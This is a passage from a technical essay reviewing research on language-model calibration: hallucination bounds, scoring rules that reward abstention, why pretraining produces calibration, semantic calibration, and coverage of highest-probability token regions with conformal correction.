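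Poor raw probabilities can still contain usable information. Dixon ran simulations in which the correct probability of each state, given the evidence, was known exactly. A correction fitted on some cases turned two models' phrase probabilities into good estimates for new cases. The results were largely stable when Dixon reworded the evidence, but changing its order affected them.

### Why matching text leads to false statements

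Even a perfect match with text would have a cost. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model calibrated to text must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if it has trained only on true ones. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible falsehood from a language model.)

Their notion of calibration applies to pieces of information, which they call factoids, and not to tokens. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated on tokens, but they mostly produced gibberish. A factoid might be that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. The argument has these premises:

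1. The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source. Each contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in them is true.
2. False factoids vastly outnumber true ones. A person eats one lunch on Tuesday, and there are countless lunches that the person doesn't eat.
3. The training data give no clue as to which unseen factoids are true. In the simplest version, all of them are equally likely to be true and equally likely to turn up in new documents.
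4. The model is calibrated to the source. Among factoids that it generates with probability z, the average probability in the source is also z.

Suppose the model trains on a million documents about lunches, and half a million of them each state a fact that appears nowhere else. A result that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good shows that this fraction is a good estimate of the fraction of new documents from the same source that would state facts missing from the training data. Here that is about half.

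A calibrated model can't restrict itself to the facts it has seen. If it did, it would give them a total probability of 100%, while the source gives them only 50%. It must spread roughly the other half over unseen factoids. Nearly all of these are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones, so about half of its statements about lunches will be false. In general, with probability at least 99%,

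rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated program whose rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so no general bound could be much stronger.

The theorem doesn't explain errors about capital cities, which appear in text many times, or about arithmetic, where rules determine the answer. It doesn't explain invented book titles well either. Publishers and authors mention real titles repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as a network's limited capacity. The third premise is also doubtful for many facts. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the pattern.

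In the proof, a "fact" is any statement that the source can produce, as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. If the source includes the myth about the brain, the myth counts as a fact, and a true statement that never occurs in the source counts as a hallucination. The theorem concerns truth only because its first premise is that the text is true.

Das and Srivastava also proved, under similar premises, that any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Miscalibration reduces false statements if it moves probability back to facts the model has seen. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this by concentrating a model's probability on well-learned facts, and found fewer false statements. In its simulations, false statements also increased with the novelty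 of the training data, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

### Abstaining, and tests that reward guessing

The original theorem does not cover prompts or "I don't know" responses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They treat generating valid statements as at least as hard as deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for validity by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the model is calibrated, the rate at which it generates errors must be at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

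The new version also gives a useful result for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the earlier bound subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves nothing. For N training examples, the new one is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated model must make errors at least 18% of the time.

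Such a model can be calibrated to correct answers too. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, each date is right 1/365 of the time, as predicted. The falsehood arises when the program draws one date and states it as plainly as a well-known fact. The model could say "I don't know" instead, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated to text, because writers who begin "She was born on" seldom end with "I don't know".

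Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, by which they mean poorly calibrated to text. Such a model can still be calibrated to correct answers. For example, a model that declines to guess unknown birthdays, and is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, fails to match text but is calibrated on the answers it gives, and the mismatch with text does not harm its users.

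Models still guess after further training, and the 2025 paper attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average. The paper proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with t stated in the question. An answer then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

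The 2026 paper tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% under ordinary scoring, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost one point. Stating that penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, and each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

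## Why learning to predict text tends to produce calibration

Nothing in pretraining measures calibration. The training program only lowers the log loss on the next token, but the base models it produces are often well calibrated, even about whether whole answers are correct. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities.
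2. If a model is miscalibrated, a simple correction to its probabilities would lower its loss.
3. Training finds simple corrections that lower the loss.
4. The test questions resemble the training text.

If all four claims are true, training has already removed most of the miscalibration that a test could find. The claims about log loss and corrections have mathematical proofs, but those about training and test questions concern real networks and real text and are harder to establish.

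### Log loss rewards true probabilities

Suppose an event has probability p and a model gives it probability q. The loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so its only minimum is at the true probability. If p is 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.611, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.765.

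This proof compares all possible predictions, but a real model can make only those its design allows, and the best of those may be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which turns a number x into a probability along a smooth S-shaped curve. The answer is "yes" in half the cases, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and "no" in the other half, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

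A smooth curve can't follow those two jumps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of 75% to some cases in the middle range, where only half the answers are "yes", and 90% to some cases in a range where every answer is "yes". Logistic regression could also have given every case 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

### A miscalibrated model could lower its loss

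Replacing every 75% with 50% and every 90% with 100% would lower the loss in that example. More generally, Błasiok and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that replaces each probability based only on its value would lower the model's expected loss.

Log loss is proper, so if a group of events happens 70% of the time, giving them all 70% produces a lower average loss than giving them all any other probability. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss by replacing each probability with the actual frequency of the events it gave that probability. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the model gave 90% to a group of answers that were right 70% of the time. Changing 90% to 70% would cut the average loss on that group from 0.765 to 0.611.

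Being calibrated is therefore much easier than matching the true probabilities. A model that gives 65% to all 200 answers is also calibrated, since no other single number would give a lower loss.

However, training only weakly discourages small errors. A forecast of 72% for something that happens 70% of the time raises the expected loss by only 0.001. Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version of the result for the Brier score, in which the corrections must change gradually with the original probability. If the best such correction would lower the score by 0.01, the calibration error (measured without bins) can be as high as 0.1.

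Researchers can also use the result to test a model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) keeps a language model fixed, fits corrections to its predictions, and measures how much they lower the log loss on held-out text. The corrections range from a single temperature to a small neural network. Any reduction proves that the model had at least that much calibration error, measured in log loss. If none of the corrections lowers the loss, the model may still be miscalibrated, because a different correction might have lowered it.

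### Does training find the corrections?

A correction that depends only on the model's own output is a simple function that a deep network could compute with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a few extra layers would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers would probably have added them. They also suggest that the training algorithm would find such an easy improvement without extra layers, though they call this "informal and speculative".

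Kalai and colleagues have a related argument about whole texts. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a number s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives these texts minus their actual total frequency. If the two differ, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. They must therefore be equal at a minimum of the loss, as long as the model's network can approximate the rescaling. This is a weak test of calibration because it uses a single threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would also pass.

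*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) goes further towards a proof. Suppose a network with n nodes is miscalibrated on a group of cases that a small network with k nodes can pick out. Attaching the small network as a correction would lower the squared error, so some network with roughly n + k nodes does better. But the lowest achievable error is between 0 and 1, so as networks grow it can fall by a large amount only a limited number of times. At all other sizes, the best network with n nodes does almost as well as the best with n + k, so the miscalibrated network wasn't close to the best of its size.

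If the small network has 100 nodes and a "large amount" means 0.01, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes. At any other size, the best network is miscalibrated by at most about 0.1 on each such group, weighted by the group's share of cases. The proof applies to networks that come close to the lowest possible loss for their size, but it doesn't establish that the usual training algorithm finds them.

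Training lowers the loss on the training data, but calibration on new cases depends on the loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated: developers had trained them on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the examples almost perfectly. Large language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the share of wrong labels, so they often continue training after the loss on new images starts to rise.

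Some corrections are too complex for training to find. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' log loss on human text with their entropy, which is the average log loss a model would get on text it generates itself. The two are equal in a model that matches human text perfectly. In four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters, entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap grew as the generated texts got longer. The paper's explanation is that a model sometimes generates an unusual token, which becomes part of the context and makes its later predictions worse. Pretraining doesn't prepare a model for this, because the context is always real text.

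Larger models were hardly better on stories and encyclopedia articles, though they were better on computer code. At a rate of improvement the researchers consider typical of ordinary text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. A temperature applied to whole texts could fix the problem without raising the log loss, but nobody can compute it because it requires summing over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues proved that a faster method exists if another model can predict the entropy of the text that might follow each token. Such a correction is complicated, so its absence from trained models is compatible with the claim that training finds simple corrections.

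### Do the test questions resemble the training text?

Strictly, the argument covers only text from the same source as the training data. Pretraining text is a mixture, and a model calibrated on the whole mixture may not be calibrated on each subject, as in the earlier example of history and chemistry. Nakkiran and colleagues respond that the possible corrections can include ones that apply to a single subject. If the network can tell a trivia question from a mathematical problem, lowering its confidence on trivia alone is also a simple correction. A model that has made all of these corrections is calibrated on each subject.

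This reply doesn't help with questions unlike anything in the training data, or with questions selected because people get them wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory allows models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't a typical sample of the training text. This exemption is reasonable, but exemptions like it make the theory harder to refute unless researchers decide before a test whether its questions are typical. The form of the prompt also matters, since a model may have seen many questions on a subject but few in the format a test uses.

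### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of calibration in large base models, had already shown that format was important. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on tasks that included MMLU and BIG-bench, a large and varied collection. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to those letters as its forecast.

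The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. It was worse in BIG-bench's usual format, where an answer can be several tokens long. Kadavath and colleagues point out that without visible options, a model might divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

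Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help. When the researchers instead proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

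Judging its own answers was harder for a model. Without solved examples in the prompt, it typically gave a probability near 50% that an answer it had generated was correct. Adding examples improved calibration.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from a question alone how likely they were to answer it correctly. To get the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the correct ones. After training on trivia, the largest models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where most were too low. So a network can learn to predict something about its answers before it writes them, at least for familiar kinds of questions. (The study also briefly examined models trained with RLHF, which were miscalibrated until the researchers raised the temperature.)

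### From wordings to meanings

Most questions people ask a model have no lettered options. For these, Nakkiran and colleagues group replies by meaning into semantic classes. The replies that named Darwin, for example, form one class with a probability of 0.85. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its most probable class has a probability of 0.7, that class is correct 70% of the time.

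It's surprising that pretraining produces this kind of calibration, because the training program scores individual tokens and has no information about which texts mean the same thing.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the link between calibration and corrections still holds for semantic classes. Suppose a model gives its top class a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that class is correct on only 60% of them. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording in the top class by 0.64 and rescales the total to 1. This lowers the top class to 60%, keeps the relative probabilities of its wordings the same, and reduces the average loss on a whole answer by about 0.023. For any way of sorting replies into classes, a model's top classes are perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

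But a language model generates one token at a time, so it can't adjust a whole class directly. It has to change the probability of each token according to where that token is likely to lead:

new p(token) is proportional to p(token) × (1 + (f − 1) × g)

Here f is the factor for the whole class, and g is the probability that the reply will end up in that class if this token comes next.

Suppose that when a model gives its top class 85%, as in the Darwin example, it is right only 75% of the time. The correction then needs a factor of about 0.53. With slightly rounded probabilities from the earlier table, the first token changes as follows:

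| Next token | Probability before | Chance that the reply then names Darwin | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 64% | 95% | 59% |
| Darwin | 24% | 100% | 21% |
| Alfred | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| The | 3% | 0% | 5% |

If "Charles" comes first, the correction also lowers the probability of "Darwin" as the next token from 95% to 91%. Together these changes lower the probability of naming Darwin to 75%.

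To make this correction, the network must compute the 85% before writing anything, as well as how each possible token would change that figure. It can do this without having learned who wrote the book, as long as it can estimate how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

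They have proved only part of this argument:

| Claim | Proved | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, it can easily learn the corrections. | A small circuit can compute the corrections from such predictions. | Training can easily produce that circuit. |
| Training leaves no easily learned correction unused. | For most network sizes, the best networks leave little room for such corrections. | Language models trained in practice do too. |
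| The top classes are calibrated exactly when no correction lowers the loss. | The whole claim | Nothing |

The argument doesn't extend to full calibration, where the possible corrections would depend on the entire list of probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such corrections for a model to learn.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Each prompt included five solved examples in the same style.

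For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies at temperature 1. For most of the math problems, a program compared the final answers. For the trivia and factual questions, another language model extracted the answers and judged which ones meant the same thing, so its mistakes could affect the results. The researchers defined the model's confidence as the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting them into bins.

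Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Model size made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. More accurate models did not have lower calibration errors. The improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found may therefore be specific to multiple-choice questions, where a model also has to match each answer to its letter.

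Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To see which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, while DPO doesn't train on one. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect DPO to preserve calibration, though it doesn't imply that DPO must destroy it. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO stage also used different training data. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that agreement among sampled answers was reliable across 20 models even where token probabilities were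 not, but it still calls for controlled tests of each training stage.

Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On the competition-level problems, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of about 0.02 for short answers, 0.03 for sentences and 0.20 with reasoning. With reasoning, the base models were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer then has a confidence of 60%. If the same thing happens on every problem, the most common answer is always right, so the model is underconfident by 40 points. The 60% is still the correct probability that any single reply is right, and the error comes from treating it as the probability that the most common answer is right.

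To correct this underconfidence, the network would have to raise the probability of lines of reasoning that lead to the most common answer. That requires predicting, before the reasoning begins, which answer will be most common. The network can't do this on a hard problem, or it wouldn't need the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues give this explanation in the abstract of their paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

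The researchers also tested this condition directly, using five Qwen2.5 base models and the three styles of answer on GSM8K. For each of the 15 combinations, they added a small set of trainable parameters to the model and trained it to give its usual final answers immediately, with no surrounding sentence or reasoning. They measured how far the trained model's distribution of answers was from the original model's. The combinations with large differences also had large calibration errors. These were the combinations with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences.

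The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so researchers could use it to predict where a base model will be miscalibrated before they can grade its answers. But 15 results from one family of models on one set of questions are limited evidence. Most of the contrast is between answers with and without reasoning, which differ in other ways too.

In an appendix, Nakkiran and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the high-probability region. Full calibration would guarantee that a 90% region contains the true answer at least 90% of the time, but a weaker condition is enough. If multiplying the probability of everything inside the region by the same factor would not lower the model's loss, for any factor and any size of region, then every region contains the true answer at least as often as it should. This condition involves far fewer corrections than full calibration, so training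 might plausibly satisfy it. However, the experiments measured calibration only for the top answer, and the earlier example with answers A, B and C shows that this doesn't guarantee an accurate region.

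## Defining and testing the region for a single prediction

Calibration on the top answer doesn't guarantee accurate regions, so coverage (the share of cases in which the region contains the true outcome) needs a separate test. The test is simplest for a single prediction, such as the next token or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, because a program can list every possible outcome with its probability.

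### The smallest set that reaches a level

To build a 90% region, a program sorts the outcomes from most to least probable and adds them to the region in that order until their total probability is at least 90%. In *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025) call the result the "highest-probability region" and define it the same way for any other level. No set with fewer outcomes reaches the level, since every outcome in the region is at least as probable as every outcome left out. If two outcomes tie at the boundary, the program needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them.

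Specifying a region requires stating the temperature, just as specifying a probability does. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four tokens, "Charles" and "Darwin" together have a probability of 88.1% at temperature 1, so the 90% region also includes "Alfred", which brings the total to 96.8%. At temperature 0.5, the first two tokens total 98.2% and are enough. At temperature 2, the first three total only 89.8%, so the region is the whole vocabulary.

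Bayesian statisticians build similar sets for unknown quantities such as a population's average height. Any set of values with a total probability of 90% is a 90% credible region, and the smallest one is the highest-density region. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) defines this region as every value whose density is at least c, where c is the highest cut-off that still gives the region the required probability. Because heights have a natural order, a statistician could instead report the middle 90% of the distribution, leaving out 5% at each end, but this doesn't work for words, which have no such order. Heights also vary continuously, so a region can usually hold exactly 90%, while a region made of whole words usually holds somewhat more. In both cases, the 90% comes from the distribution's own probabilities, and checking whether the regions contain the true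 value that often requires comparing them with real outcomes.

Language-model developers use the same set when generating text. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the program draws the next token only from the smallest set with a total probability of at least p. It divides each probability in the set by that total so that they add up to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p, and compares the method with top-k sampling, which always keeps the k most probable tokens. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99%. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 then keeps only "4", while top-k sampling with k at 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", the top-p set might contain more than 50 foods, and top-k sampling with k at 5 would exclude most of them.

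A top-k set has no fixed probability level, but one can add up the probabilities of its tokens in each context. Text generated by top-p sampling can't be used to test coverage, because every token in it was picked from inside the region. The test has to use tokens from human-written text or answers known to be correct.

### What full calibration guarantees

Cases with the same list of probabilities q share the same region S, since the region depends only on the list. If the model is fully calibrated, the true answer Y satisfies

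P(Y is in S | q) = sum over k in S of P(Y = k | q) = sum over k in S of q_k ≥ level

The first step holds because only one answer can be true, the second by the definition of full calibration, and the third because of how the program built the region. Averaging over all the lists gives a coverage of at least the level. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this result as folklore. The result holds at every level, and a similar argument applies to any other set chosen using only the list. For example, a fully calibrated model's top-k sets contain the true outcome at a rate equal to their average probability.

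Top-answer calibration guarantees only one term of that sum. That is why the 90% region covered only 70% in the earlier example, where a model gave (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to answers A, B and C and their real frequencies were (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A test detects this problem only at levels above 70% and up to 90%. At levels up to 60%, the region is A alone, which is right 60% of the time. Above 60% and up to 90%, the region is A and B, which together are right 70% of the time. Above 90%, the region contains all three answers, so it always includes the correct one.

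A region can also have correct coverage when the individual probabilities are wrong. If the real frequencies were (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the 90% region would cover exactly 90%, but the 60% region, which contains only the top answer, would cover just 30%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model can have correct coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others.

### Testing all levels at once

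One calculation per case is enough to check every level:

1. Take the model's list of probabilities and find the outcome that actually occurred.
2. Add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as likely as the true one, including the true one. The total is the score for that case.
3. For each level, compute the share of cases with a score at or below it.
4. Compare that share with the level.

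A low score means the true outcome was near the top of the list. If a model is overconfident, too many true outcomes are far down the list, so too few scores fall below 0.9.

A perfect model would also fail this version of the test. Suppose it always gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they occur with those frequencies. The scores are then 0.6, 0.9 and 1 in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, so only 60% of scores are at or below 0.8. Only A has a score of at most 0.8, but the 80% region also includes B and holds 90% of the probability. No set of whole outcomes here holds exactly 80%, and the highest-probability region is defined to overshoot rather than fall short. Kazantsev and colleagues note that it overshoots even with the true probabilities.

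Randomising the score corrects this:

score = total probability of outcomes ranked above the true one + U × probability of the true one

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each case. The list can be pictured as a bar of length 1, cut into one piece per answer, with each piece as long as the probability the model gives that answer. The true outcome determines which piece the score falls in, and U determines where in that piece. If the model is fully calibrated, each answer occurs as often as the model predicts, so the scores are spread evenly along the bar. This holds for every list, so it also holds for all the cases together. Apart from chance variation, exactly 90% of scores should then be at or below 0.9.

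For the miscalibrated model, the points are not spread evenly:

| True answer | Predicted | Actual frequency | Range of randomised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 to 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 0.9 to 1 |

The top tenth of the range contains 30% of the scores, and only 70% are at or below 0.9.

The same method can produce regions that hold exactly 90% on average if it randomly leaves out the last outcome some of the time. In the Darwin example, the program would add "Alfred" in 22% of cases. This is useful for testing but awkward for anyone using the region, because it can be empty. If a single token has a probability of 99%, the randomised 90% region is empty about 9% of the time.

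For numerical forecasts, statisticians use a closely related score called the probability integral transform, which is the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one observed. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits a 2007 paper by Brockwell with the randomised version for outcomes that don't vary continuously. When numerical forecasts are too narrow, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, producing the U-shaped histogram described in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025). The region's scores increase from the most to the least likely outcome, so overconfidence makes them cluster only near 1.

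*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare such scores with an even spread. The test finds the largest gap between any level and the share of scores at or below it. With 1,000 independent cases, a calibrated model would show a gap of more than about 4.3 percentage points only 5% of the time. The miscalibrated model above would show a gap of about 20 points. Passing the test doesn't prove full calibration, because errors in different lists can cancel out.

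A simpler method, which needs no random numbers, compares coverage with the probability the regions actually hold. If a model's 90% regions hold 92% of the probability on average, they should contain the true outcome 92% of the time. Kazantsev and colleagues extend this comparison to the top one, two, three and more outcomes in each case. They group all these sets by predicted probability and average the gaps between prediction and coverage. This average would be uninformative for a language model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, because nearly all the sets would hold close to 100% of the probability and their tiny gaps would hide any errors among the leading tokens.

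### What tests of language models have found

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested whether top-p sets contain the actual next token with probability p. They used OPT, a family of open base models, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and compared 245,923 next-token predictions with the actual tokens. Most of the detailed results are for the 350-million-parameter model, but the patterns were very similar in the others.

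Top-p sets with p at 0.9 contained the true token less than 90% of the time. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten equal groups by entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. For each group, they found the threshold that would have included 90% of the true tokens, using the scores without randomisation. This threshold was always above 0.9 and was highest in the groups with the lowest entropy. When they pooled all the predictions, the threshold exceeded the desired coverage at every level, by slightly more in the larger models. They concluded that OPT models are overconfident, and that the overconfidence is worst when entropy is low and grows moderately with model size.

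The low coverage is good evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model's regions would have had coverage above 90%. The thresholds are weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives its top token 99% in a group of contexts and is right 99% of the time. Every score in that group is at least 0.99, so the threshold is too, and this method would label a calibrated model overconfident. The effect is largest where the model is most certain, which matches the reported pattern. It could also explain the trend with model size if the larger models' distributions were more concentrated. The paper notes that no choice of region size can produce 90% coverage when one token has more than 90%, but it doesn't randomise the scores, which would have separated this effect from real overconfidence.

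Later results for two of the same models suggest that the shortfall is small. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) measured coverage on 1,000 sentences from web pages. Ordinary top-p sets at 0.9 covered 89.1% of the true tokens for the 350-million-parameter OPT model and 89.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Because these sets usually hold more than 0.9 of the model's probability, the real shortfall is probably somewhat more than one point. Coverage did not decline with size between these two models.

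The closest test on newer models comes from research into why machine-written text is easy to detect. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often sampling rules exclude the tokens that people actually wrote. They used 5,261 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and five base models: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B. They also report the average probability each set held, which allows a fair comparison:

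| Set of tokens | Average probability held | Human tokens inside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 72% | 70.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 92% | 91.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 96% | 95.3% |
| 10 most probable | 82% | 81.2% |
| 50 most probable | 92% | 91.9% |

Coverage is lower than predicted in every row, but never by more than two points, and rounding could account for up to half a point. These base models therefore appear only slightly overconfident on average. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that this match doesn't establish calibration, because the figures combine many contexts. The fiction and Wikipedia passages were also probably in the models' training data, which would make the models look better than they would on new text.

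No published study appears to have run this test on instruction-tuned models. Garcés Arias and colleagues call for comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, under identical sampling rules. Indirect evidence suggests that instruction tuning shrinks the regions. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF put nearly all their next-token probability on a single token, more so than base models did. When Lovering and colleagues asked models to draw a whole number at random from a range, the most probable number received an average probability of 66% in instruction-tuned models and 28% in base models, compared with an ideal average of 23%. If a model gives 66% to a number whose real chance is 23%, its 60% region contains only that number and covers the outcome 23% of the time.

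That example concerns simulated chance. On factual questions, a smaller region is better if the model is right as often as the region implies, so only a coverage test could show whether instruction-tuned models' regions are too small.

### Correcting the region with held-out cases

When regions cover too little, one can enlarge them without changing the model. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases, whose true outcomes are known, to choose a new threshold. For 90% coverage with n held-out cases, the procedure is:

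1. Compute the score of the true outcome in each held-out case.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new case, compute the score each possible outcome would have if it were the true one. The region contains all the outcomes with scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The new case's true outcome also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, so that their order makes no difference, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the region contains the true outcome. In general,

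level ≤ P(region contains the true outcome) ≤ level + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The theorem holds regardless of the model's quality and for other scores too.

The probability in the theorem is an average over possible sets of held-out cases as well as over new cases, as *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) points out in its proof for multiple-choice questions. With 99 held-out cases, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With eight or fewer, position 0.9 × (n + 1) is beyond the end of the list, so the region has to include every outcome.

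The procedure corrects coverage but keeps the model's ranking. For the miscalibrated model with answers A, B and C, 30% of the scores without randomisation equal 1, so the threshold is 1 and the region contains all three answers. With randomised scores, the threshold is about 0.967. The region then always contains A and B, and contains C in two-thirds of cases, which gives 90% coverage. The set of A and C would also give 90% coverage and would be smaller, but the procedure can't produce it because the model ranks B above C.

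Kazantsev and colleagues convert the corrected regions back into probabilities by adjusting the temperature separately for each case, so that the region holds at least 90% of the predicted probability, with as little excess as possible. They tested the method on image classifiers. On photographs of plants and animals in 10,000 categories, it reduced the gap between coverage and 90% from 9.6 percentage points to 0.2.

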